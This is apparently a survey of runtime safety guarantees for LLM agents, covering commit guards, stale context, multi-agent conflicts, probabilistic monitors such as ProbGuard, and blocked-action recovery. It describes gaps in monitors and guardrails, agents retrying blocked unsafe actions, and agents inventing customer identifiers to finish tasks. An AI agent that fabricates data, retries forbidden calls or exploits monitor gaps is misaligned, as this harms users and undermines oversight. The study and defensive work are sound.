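The deletion command took its snapshot of the job table before it waited for the lock. The fix is to take the lock in one command and search the job table in the next. The second command gets a new snapshot, which includes the job, so the agent doesn't delete f. If the deletion gets the lock first, the scheduler has to wait and can then detect that f is gone before it adds the job.

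Zheng and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version under each timing. The table shows the share of trials in which a file was marked as deleted while a job still referred to it.

| Deletion method | Job committed earlier | Job added during the deletion | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the file's row | 100% | 100% | 2.10 |
| Row condition and job search | 0% | 100% | 2.11 |
| Lock first, then job search | 0% | 0% | 2.31 |

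All three methods deleted the file in every trial without a job, so the repair blocked no benign deletions. It added about 0.2 milliseconds. However, every program that adds a job must take the same lock. If one old script writes to the job table directly, the guarantee no longer holds for its jobs. Running both programs as serialisable transactions would let the database detect the conflict, but every program would still have to use them.

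### An approval held in another system

A database can't lock facts it doesn't hold, such as the approvals in the storage company's authorisation service. The owner can revoke an approval after the check but before the deletion.

ShiftGuard includes this arrangement, in which the program asks a separate service for permission and then makes a conditional write that covers everything else. In the forced trials, 9.1% of the writes were unsafe. This figure also reflects the design of the trials, because someone withdrew permission between the check and the write in 320 of them, and the write went through every time. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.5% of the writes were unsafe.

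The company could keep the approvals in the storage database, so that one command can check them. A revocation would then take effect when it reaches that database. If the approvals have to stay where they are, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the write carry a token from the authorisation service and that the storage system verify the token as part of the write.

A token by itself proves only that the approval was valid when the service issued it. But suppose each token lasts five seconds, and the service waits until every token it has issued for that file has expired before confirming a revocation to the owner. Then, if the two systems' clocks agree, no deletion can happen after a confirmed revocation. The owner may wait up to five seconds, which seems acceptable for most files.

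Many systems instead rely on copies. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington describes Agent-Lock, a rule-checking program for agents that respond to cyberattacks. Such an agent might disconnect an infected computer from the network, which would be disastrous if the whole company needed that computer to log in. Agent-Lock blocks disruptive actions on the most critical machines, and Addington proves that it does so whatever the model proposes, even if an attacker has tampered with a log entry.

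The proof assumes that the list of critical machines is correct. Agent-Lock copies the list from the company's records every hour and keeps entries for up to 60 minutes, so an entry could be nearly two hours old. Agent-Lock sensibly treats machines missing from the list as critical. But a machine that took over the login service ten minutes ago could still be listed as non-critical, and Agent-Lock could then allow the agent to disconnect it.

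In 50 invented incidents, Agent-Lock reduced harmful actions from 14% to 0% when the activity was unusual but safe, and from 22% to 0% when the logs contained traps. It kept 94% of correct responses, compared with 98% without it. None of these tests used an outdated list, and Addington leaves that to future work.

### Can the model tell when its information is out of date?

If a model's confidence dropped when its information was out of date, software could use low confidence as a reason to check again. Zheng and colleagues had the models state their confidence in each proposal and tested how well it separated safe actions from unsafe ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen safe action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.40 and 0.57.

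The two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. With direct writes, 38.5% and 41.7% of their decisions were unsafe, about the same as for the small models. Since the change was hidden from every model, these results don't show that confidence is useless for errors that a model could notice.

The model's response to a block depends more on the explanation it receives. The researchers blocked 1,839 proposed actions that the state change had made wrong, so repeating any of them would be an error. They gave four small models different explanations and counted how often each model proposed the blocked action again.

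| Explanation after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| The named precondition that failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the current state and explaining that a precondition had failed. Naming the precondition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The guard would block an unsafe retry whatever the explanation, so a better explanation doesn't strengthen the guarantee, but it saves time and reduces the number of attempts that could get through a gap in the contract.

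### Two agents and one budget

When several agents share a system, they can all follow their rules and still leave the system in a state the company forbids. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A wants to spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Each sees only its own spending, and either purchase alone would fit the budget, but together they come to $105,000.

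Database researchers call this *write skew*. Each program reads facts that the other is about to change, and then the two write to different places. A version guard doesn't help if each agent writes only to its own row, because the other agent never changes that row. The same thing happens with the deleted file that has a new job. The agent checks for jobs before deleting the file, while the scheduler checks the file before adding a job.

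The company can fix the budget problem simply by keeping the total in one row and allowing a purchase only if the new total is at most $100,000. The shared rule then becomes an ordinary conditional write.

Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, handles any number of such rules. Agents propose changes to the shared state, and an ordinary program considers the proposals one at a time. It accepts a change only if every *invariant* (a statement that must always be true) still holds afterwards. The theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. The argument is the same induction that works for a runtime monitor, but here the program that checks the changes is also the only one that can change the state.

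One of Sterling's applications is billing for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has not had a positive test for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a relapse, the limit is one in seven days. Suppose he has a detailed test on 23 March and relapses on 26 March, and his clinic orders another detailed test that day. A billing agent with the old record would approve the payment, but the program that also reads the clinical record would reject it.

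An expert first writes an *ontology*, a structured description of the field's things, processes and rules. A language model then derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it. Like a runtime monitor, the theorem doesn't cover rules that this process misses or payments that bypass the program.

### Several agents working for minutes

Checking one write at a time is not always enough, because an agent's whole plan can depend on something it read at the start. *CoAgent* describes such a failure in a test on a live cluster of cloud services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a test copy of one of those services.

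Agent A listed the services before the test copy existed. Agent B read the faulty version number before A repaired it, and created the copy with that version. Both agents reported success, but the new copy was running the faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Giving the agents separate things to write would not have helped, since A changed only existing services and B only added a new one.

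The standard remedies work here, but they are slow. Agents using a small, cheap model ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each. The table compares several methods with running the agents one after the other.

| Method | What went wrong | Speed | Text generated and read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold locks until the agent finishes | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04× | not stated |
| Check for conflicts, restart if there are any | 0.95 restarts per trial | 0.93× | 1.83× |
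| CoAgent | 5 misjudged notices in 100 trials | 1.4× | 1.15× |

A *deadlock* occurs when two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds, so one of them must give up and start again. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they read many pieces of data before they act. Without coordination, only 13% of the trials ended correctly.

CoAgent instead decides at the start which agent counts as first. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the software sends the later agent a notice with the new value. The model decides whether the change affects its work and repairs only the parts that depended on the old value. In the example, B received a notice and corrected the version of its copy with one command. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other and 63.7 with restarts.

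The paper proves that the final state is the same as if the agents had run in the chosen order. The proof assumes, among other things, that every change goes through registered tools and that a model repairs its work correctly after receiving a notice. The guarantee therefore depends on the model, which wrongly treated a notice as irrelevant in five of the 100 trials.

The guarantee is also limited to the state at the end of the run. For several seconds in the example, the cluster contained a copy with the faulty software. This is acceptable if nobody uses the copy until both agents have finished, but a guarantee about the final state doesn't help with an action such as a payment. CoAgent waits until all earlier agents have finished before it allows any action that it can't undo.

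### Refreshing what the agent has read

Notices also help a single agent, because old results stay in the text that the model reads on each turn. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings and finds that orders of $100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the minimum to $50. When a user asks about a $60 order, the agent relies on the old setting and wrongly answers that it doesn't qualify.

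The Concord system records which file each result came from. When the file changes, Concord replaces the old passage in the model's text if the change is small. If the change is large, it removes the passage and prompts the agent to reread the file.

The researchers tested it on 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. They put a false fact in a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the true one. The table shows how many questions the agent answered correctly with no notice of the change, with an alert that the file had changed, with a tool that displayed the exact change, and with Concord.

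| Model | No notice | Alert | Change displayed | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed, so the errors came from the outdated text. Alerts worked if the agent acted on them. GLM 5.2 often didn't reread a file after an alert, but it was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did. Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than displaying the changes did.

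The perfect score comes from 40 constructed tasks with local files, and the prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool. Concord also doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent wrote from the old information. If the storage agent noted "f is unused, delete it later", the note would remain after Concord updated the list of jobs. A refresh can also come too late, so the deletion still needs a commit guard.

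### When a service offers no conditional write

Many outside services carry out whatever request they receive. An email service sends the message, and an older storage system may accept "delete f" with no version number or condition. The company then has no way to make the service perform the check and the action as a single step.

If the company controls every program that uses the service, it can build the guard itself. It puts a small program in front of the service, gives only that program the password, and has it check and carry out one request at a time. This gives the same protection as a lock, as long as the facts it checks can change only through that program. An employee who changes one of those facts on the service's website would break the guarantee.

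Otherwise, the best option is often to check again at the last moment. In ShiftGuard's timed runs, an ordinary program that read the state just before a direct write had an unsafe rate of at most 0.2%. That may be good enough for files the company can restore, but it is much less reassuring if an attacker can time the change to happen between the read and the write.

Asking a person to approve the action usually makes the gap longer. The approver may catch a bad decision, but they see the state at the time of the request. If they answer after ten minutes, and harmful changes occur once an hour on average, there is about a 15% chance that one has occurred in the meantime. The software should therefore check the conditions again after approval, as close to the action as the service allows.

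## What can be promised when the state is uncertain?

A commit guard works only for facts that a system can check and keep from changing during the write, and many facts don't allow this. A robot estimates its surroundings from sensors, a company can't lock another organisation's records, and some actions do harm only later, depending on what happens next. In such cases a company can usually promise only a probability that an action is correct.

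Suppose the storage agent deletes the local copy of a file only if an outside provider reports that the backup is complete. A guard can check the report but not the backup itself. If 2% of backups are incomplete, and the provider wrongly reports 5% of those as complete, then the chance that a file reported as complete has no full backup is

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

That is about ten lost files in 10,000 deletions. If an outage raises the share of incomplete backups to 20%, the losses rise to about 120 in 10,000, even though the report is as accurate as before. A promise based on an uncertain reading therefore depends on how often the bad state occurs, which the company may not know.

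### ProbGuard: estimating the chance that a run stays safe

Harm that builds up over time causes a different problem. A household robot may turn on the stove, leave the kitchen and start another job without breaking the ten-minute rule. An exact monitor could block only the step that breaks the rule, and by then the robot may be too far away to get back. The shields that robotics researchers use look further ahead, but they need a model of the environment. ProbGuard, which Wang, Wei and colleagues first released in 2025 as Pro2Guard, learns a rough model from recorded runs:

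1. An expert defines the unsafe state and the yes-or-no conditions, or *predicates*, that describe it. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed.
2. The developers record runs of the agent and reduce each moment to its answers to these questions. Three predicates give at most eight states, and the expert rules out impossible ones.
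3. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 of those times the next state had the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so it doesn't treat an event as impossible just because no recorded run contained it.
4. From these probabilities it computes, for each state, the chance of never reaching the unsafe one.
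5. During a new run, ProbGuard finds the current state and intervenes if its chance of staying safe is below a threshold θ.

The model from step 3 is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If u(s) is the chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state from state s, then

u(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · u(s′)

where u is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 once the task has ended safely. For example, let A be "stove on, robot in the kitchen" and B "stove on, robot away for less than ten minutes". From A, the robot finishes safely 70% of the time and goes to B 30% of the time. From B, it returns to A 80% of the time and stays away too long 20% of the time. Then u(A) = 0.3 · u(B) and u(B) = 0.8 · u(A) + 0.2, so u(A) is about 8% and u(B) about 26%. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would leave the robot alone in A, where it has a 92% chance of staying safe, and intervene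 in B, where the chance is 74%.

### What the PAC guarantee covers

Wang, Wei and colleagues prove that the learning procedure is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). If it collects enough runs, then

Pr(|estimated chance of safety − true chance| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability reflects the randomness of the sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth. The theorem limits the estimate's error but not how dangerous the agent is, so an estimate that the robot will cause a fire in 40% of runs could satisfy it.

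The "true chance" is also the chance given by an ideal Markov chain with the same predicates. If the predicates don't record whether the pan contains water or oil, the chain averages over both, and more runs will not correct this. And because the chain has no memory, it gives the same estimate for a robot that has just ignored two warnings as for one that has ignored none. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of predicates.

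ProbGuard's guarantee also does not cover what happens after an intervention. ProbGuard learns from runs without a monitor, so once it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, the agent may behave in ways that did not occur in those runs.

The experiments also used too few runs for the theorem to apply. For the household tasks, the full guarantee at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the chain, but Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 per task. For driving, the full guarantee is impractical because a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. The chance of an eventual crash then depends on the ratio between very small probabilities, and a tiny error in one of them can change the answer completely. A weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks requires 185 to 1,016 runs. It omits the correction for unseen events, so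 a crash that never happened in the recorded runs is treated as impossible.

### Results in kitchens and cars

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. ProbGuard either stopped the run or showed the agent the rule it was at risk of breaking and prompted it to reconsider.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
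| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Ask to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm but also ended most of the runs that would have gone well. Asking the agent to reconsider was better on both measures than stopping it at θ = 0.5. But the agent can ignore the advice, and about one run in seven was still unsafe. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task from runs of that task, so the results don't show how ProbGuard would perform on an unfamiliar task.

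The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system with no language model. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats its expiry as unsafe, which relies on Lamport's point that a requirement with a deadline is a safety property. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

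A company could choose θ by comparing costs. An intervention that costs c and prevents a harm costing L is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above c/L, so θ should be 1 − c/L. If an interruption costs $20 and a fire costs $20,000, θ would be 0.999. But an estimate that may be wrong by ten percentage points (ε = 0.1) can't distinguish 99.9% from 90%. Reducing ε to 0.001 could take up to about 10,000 times as many runs, because the required number grows with 1/ε² in the worst case.

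*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that software should never relax such a threshold on its own, because an attacker could learn to trigger the relaxation. Wrongly blocking an action causes problems, but a person can review and reverse the decision, whereas data theft can't be undone. This is a sensible default for deletions and payments, but it is less convincing when delay causes the damage, such as when a monitor stops a security agent from disconnecting an infected computer.

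### Three kinds of condition, checkable at three times

ProbGuard puts every kind of danger into one model. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

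| Time of check | What the check can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before observing the world | The request, the company's rules and the user's role | Reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| After estimating the world's state | Sensor readings and current restrictions | Skip Room 15, where staff are carrying out a clinical procedure |
| During execution | The robot's actual movements | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

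Each layer has a probabilistic contract to deliver a certain property with at least a certain probability if an assumption holds. That property becomes the next layer's assumption. The first layer delivers a permitted plan. The second assumes the plan is permitted and delivers conditions in which the robot can work safely, such as a speed limit in a dim corridor. The third assumes those conditions hold, and it limits force and prevents collisions.

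The argument for three layers starts with timing requirements. The system must confirm that the plan is permitted before it acts, since it may be unable to undo an action. It can't confirm that the surroundings are suitable until it has observed them, or that a movement is safe until the movement is under way. The proof considers two runs with the same plan, one in a suitable building and one in an unsuitable building. A check based only on the plan must give the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A similar comparison shows that the second and third layers must be separate. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified layers either breaks one of the requirements or implicitly contains all three layers.

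### Are three layers "structurally required"?

The part about timing is sound. The same reasoning set a lower bound on the storage agent's error rate, where one observation fitted two live states. The number three is harder to justify, because the requirements already describe three stages. The words "in disguise" also make the conclusion hard to refute with most counterexamples. A single monitor that checks permission first, then the surroundings, then each movement would count as three layers with hidden boundaries.

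Bensalem and colleagues reply that nobody can certify hidden stages separately. But a single program could record each of its three verdicts, and a tester could estimate how often each is right, so the difference would be in documentation.

The boundaries also depend on the task. The robot may be unable to check the rule "Do not disturb residents who are resting" in advance, because it may have to look into the room to know whether the resident is asleep. The storage agent's permission depends on the owner's approval, which can change up to the moment of deletion. An agent that edits a private document may need only one stage after the plan, while a payment that passes through several banks may need more than three in total.

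A designer could also avoid a later check by designing for the worst case. A robot that always moves slowly enough for the worst corridor doesn't need to measure the light. Bensalem and colleagues dismiss such designs as too restrictive, which is often true, but that is a practical judgement and not a logical necessity. They qualify their title's claim in the appendix, where they grant that certification in one layer is possible under some definitions. It does follow that the system has to check each condition at a time when the necessary facts exist.

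They also answer four alternative views:

- Training could make the whole system safe without layers. They regard training as a useful complement, but doubt that it can replace contracts, because someone has to certify the result.
- Yes-or-no guarantees would be better than probabilities. They agree where such guarantees are possible, but argue that a random model and imperfect sensors rule them out for the system as a whole. This goes too far for some software agents. An exact monitor's proof holds however randomly the model behaves, as long as the monitor has the facts it needs.
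- Three checks take too long. They limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan, and suggest running some checks in parallel.
- A system could be safe and useless. They accept that their contracts do not measure completed work, and cite VeriGuard's results as a sign that the conflict may be manageable.

### Combining the layers' promises

Let Fᵢ be the event that layer i fails. The chance that at least one layer fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, because the sum counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. So

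Pr(no layer fails) ≥ 1 − Pr(F₁) − Pr(F₂) − … − Pr(Fₙ)

If three layers each fail at most 1% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are related. For a hundred steps that each fail at most 1% of the time, the same formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, which is no guarantee. The bound can't be raised without further assumptions about how the failures are related. If every run fails at exactly one step, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, then no run succeeds even though each step is 99% reliable.

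A better result requires knowing how likely each step is to succeed given that all earlier steps did. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step succeeds.

| What the company knows about each of 100 steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| It fails at most 1% of the time | At least 0% |
| It fails at most 1% of the time in runs where every earlier step succeeded | At least 36.6% |
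| It fails at most 0.01% of the time | At least 99% |

The second row doesn't require the steps to be independent, but the company has to measure each step on runs that have gone well so far. An exact monitor avoids the arithmetic, because if no single step can cause a violation, a run of a hundred steps can't either.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the formula with three layers that succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, which gives at least a 77% chance that all three succeed. They then offer a tighter "lower bound" that adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together. The result is too high to be a lower bound because it doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail together, as the exact formula does. In their example it is 83.0%, while the exact value is 82.6%. A company could safely add back only two of the three pairs, which gives 81%.

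### When components fail together

Shared failures help when every step must succeed, because they concentrate errors in fewer runs, but they hurt when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often failures coincided in 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the trials in which at least one did. Each agent failed roughly 39% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, that figure would have been only about a quarter. Some of the overlap may come from the first agent passing on bad work. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, so shared weaknesses probably matter too. Choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly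 further.

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of forbidden deletions. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of those deletions get past both. If their errors overlap by 90%, about 4.7% do, and the second checker adds almost nothing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often components succeed together, then calculating the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, data on single stages and pairs gave a minimum of 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%. They warn against assuming a convenient statistical pattern for the shared failures instead. In their example, such a model predicts that all three components succeed 39.2% of the time, while another pattern with the same single and paired success rates gives 33.0%. Collecting more data on single components and pairs would not correct a wrong prediction and would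 only increase confidence in it.

If the company can run the whole system, it can count how many complete runs succeed. Each run is one sample, so it doesn't matter how the steps within it depend on each other.

### A bound on drift

Agent Behavioral Contracts, one of the monitors that He and colleagues compared with Soteria, gives guarantees about whole sessions. It divides constraints into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. As Bhardwaj and colleagues restate it, an agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if it has a probability of at least p of breaking no hard constraint in the session, and also a probability of at least p of recovering within k steps whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ.

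The framework also has a theorem about *drift*, a score D from 0 to 1 that combines broken constraints with changes in the agent's mix of actions. The theorem assumes that D follows

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and the last term is random noise of size σ. The long-run average of the drift D is α/γ, where α and the correction γD balance. The chance that D exceeds this average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). With α = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, drift averages 0.2 and exceeds 0.5 at most about 1.1% of the time.

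Bhardwaj and colleagues present γ > α as the design rule because it keeps average drift below 1. But the drift score can't exceed 1 by definition, so the rule guarantees very little, and a company would need a much lower limit. The result also assumes that the equation describes the agent well and that its rates stay constant. Most importantly, the score is an average over constraints and recent actions, so a storage agent could delete one locked file in a long session and hardly change it.

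### Dependent samples and changing systems

All these probabilities come from recorded runs, and the usual formulas treat each observation as independent. An agent's steps are not, because the model reads its earlier steps before choosing the next. For a simple process in which the correlation between neighbouring steps is r, and fades by the same factor with each further step, n steps carry about as much information about an average as

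n · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.9, a thousand steps are worth about 53, and the margin of error is more than four times as wide as the usual formula gives.

The company also has to know r. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) notes that most PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data rely on features of the process that nobody knows in practice. Its method estimates one such feature, the *pseudo-spectral gap*, which reflects how quickly a Markov chain's state stops depending on where it started. With this estimate, some bounds can be calculated from the data alone, but only if the process is a Markov chain whose behaviour does not change over time. Bensalem and colleagues list several other partial remedies and conclude that none yet handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layer and shared failures together.

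Drift in the outside world is a more serious problem, because collecting more data from last month can't correct for what has changed since. In the robot and stove example, if the household starts sending the robot on longer errands and its chance of returning from B in time falls from 80% to 60%, the true chance of staying safe from A drops from 92% to 85%. ProbGuard should then intervene in A, but it doesn't update its chain during use, so it still calculates 92% and does nothing. HC-RLHF's bound on average cost fails in the same way when users' requests change.

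A new model version also makes the estimates out of date. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the assumptions causes only a small loss in the guarantee. This requires a way to measure how much two behaviours differ. Engineers can do that for speeds and distances, but nobody has a satisfactory measure for plans written in ordinary language.

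Companies can at least keep testing. An ordinary confidence bound assumes that someone fixed the number of runs in advance, so a team that checks the bound after every run and stops when it looks good will be overconfident. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a test that remains valid however often the team checks and whenever it stops.

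## What happens after an action is blocked or turns out wrong?

A user asks the storage agent to free up 10 gigabytes, and the agent tries to delete a large locked file. The monitor blocks the call, so the file is safe, but the user still has no space. To finish the task, the agent has to wait for the lock, choose another file or ask the user what else it can delete. The monitor's proof doesn't cover whether the agent will do any of these.

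The safe success rate measures how often the agent gets there. For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if task i ends in the right state and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run broke at least one rule and 0 if not. Then

safe success rate = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

For example, an agent without a monitor might complete 85 of 100 requests but break a rule in 25 of those, for a success rate of 85% and a safe success rate of 60%. An exact monitor would prevent all the violations. If the agent never recovers from a block, those 25 tasks fail and the safe success rate stays at 60%. If it finds a permitted way to finish ten of them, the rate rises to 70%. If the monitor is inexact and also blocks permitted actions, causing five otherwise safe and successful tasks to fail, the rate is 65%. So a monitor raises the safe success rate only if the agent recovers from some blocks.

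The outcome check and the safety check have to cover the same runs, because you can't tell from separate averages how often a run passes both. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which covers twenty tasks about failing computer services, 1,139 of 3,000 trials passed both checks and 1,236 passed only one.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how blocking actions affects whole tasks. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench three times each, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest version, the agent made its tool calls directly. In another, the same model served as a planner that chose the next step, an actor that wrote the call, and a verifier that accepted or rejected it, with the company's rules in the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the actor read the reason and tried again. A third version had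 a verifier without the rules.

In retail, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposed calls that broke a rule. But the safe success rate was below 5% in seven of the eight settings with a verifier. The table gives percentages for the simplest version and the version whose verifier had the rules.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
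|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The rates were as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause them. The "tax" is mainly extra computation, as the versions with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

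Most of the violations in retail came from invented data. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task without confirming who the customer was. Sah and colleagues found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The verifier's prompt instructed it to approve every tool that searches for data, so it would probably have approved this lookup. The 94.1% figure therefore seems to leave out most of the invented identifiers. An exact program could catch them by checking that each identifier came from the user or an earlier tool result.

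Dantas and colleagues instead attribute the low rates to agents looking for other unsafe routes after a block. But the agents invented identifiers even when nothing blocked them. Rejections also made less difference than this explanation suggests. Runs with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only a rejection and 7.7% for runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

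The design also didn't guarantee that each action was correct, because the verifier was itself a language model and the agent's last proposal ran anyway after three rejections in a row. Proposals ran this way in only 28 runs, so it hardly affected the results.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding "Very Low", because it rests on one study that nobody has independently replicated. They cite a related benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, but that test did not involve blocking.

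### When blocking helps

Exact checks have produced better results on similar tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests four short programs that read the database before each change and reject calls that break a rule. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on τ²-bench's airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second trial with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

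Part of the gain probably comes from tasks in which the right outcome is to change nothing. If a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, blocking it leaves the database in the correct state even if the agent does nothing else. In other tasks the agent must recover after a block, and the results are weaker. On the 26 tasks in which a check rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of the runs still failed.

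Nearly all the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it rejected a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in retail, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. If a check crashes, the original call goes ahead, so the crash doesn't block a harmless call, but a bug in the check can let a violation through.

In some tasks, the agent can't finish alone without breaking a rule. In *NOMOS*, for example, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Because an attacker could have altered the file, the rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. The real payee's account number appears only in the file, so the rule blocks the legitimate payment too. The agent would have to ask the user for the number.

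Software can make recovery easier by naming the rule that failed (LeanGuard), showing the permitted next steps (Soteria), or supplying the current state (ShiftGuard). The benefit depends on the model. Sankar and colleagues found that when denials included explanations, task success rose by 4.4 percentage points for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters but fell by 6.5 points for one with 27 billion.

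A person needs to take over when an agent keeps proposing forbidden calls. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), once an agent has used up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history, including the feedback the agent received.

### A guardrail that proposes something safer

Refusing to act can cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next command leaves the car on course to hit it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore trained a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, as shields do in robotics.

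Their method starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. If z is the agent's picture of the situation, built from what it has read and done, then its value is the smallest margin ahead when the agent does its best to avoid failure:

V(z) = max over policies π of ( min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

Q(z, a) is the corresponding value if the agent takes action a first. The guardrail allows the agent's action if its Q is above zero. Otherwise, it replaces that action with the one that has the highest Q.

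For example, a shopping agent must keep a bank balance of at least $800. The balance is $1,000, a $100 bill is due tomorrow, and the agent proposes to spend $150. The purchase would leave $850, so a monitor that checks only the next state would allow it. But the bill would then reduce the balance to $750, so Q is −50. The guardrail might remove the item from the basket instead.

Nobody can compute Q exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it. They used reinforcement learning in three simulations: steering a car, shopping online and advising a human driver. Because it learned from actual outcomes, such as collisions and overspending, this guardrail predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text. Agents also balanced safety and task performance better with it than with guardrails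 that only block actions. It can protect different agents without access to their weights.

This approach puts a learned model back in the trusted base. If the model estimates Q as +10 when the true value is −50, the purchase goes ahead. The replacement action also comes from the model and could be wrong. Even an exact Q would not rule out every failure, because Pandya and colleagues calculate it by averaging over what the agent might observe next, and a positive average can include a few disastrous cases.

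A company can keep its per-action guarantee by sending the replacement action through the same exact monitor and commit guard as any other call. This works well when a safe option that needs no training is always available. The storage agent can keep the file, but a car travelling at speed may have no such option.

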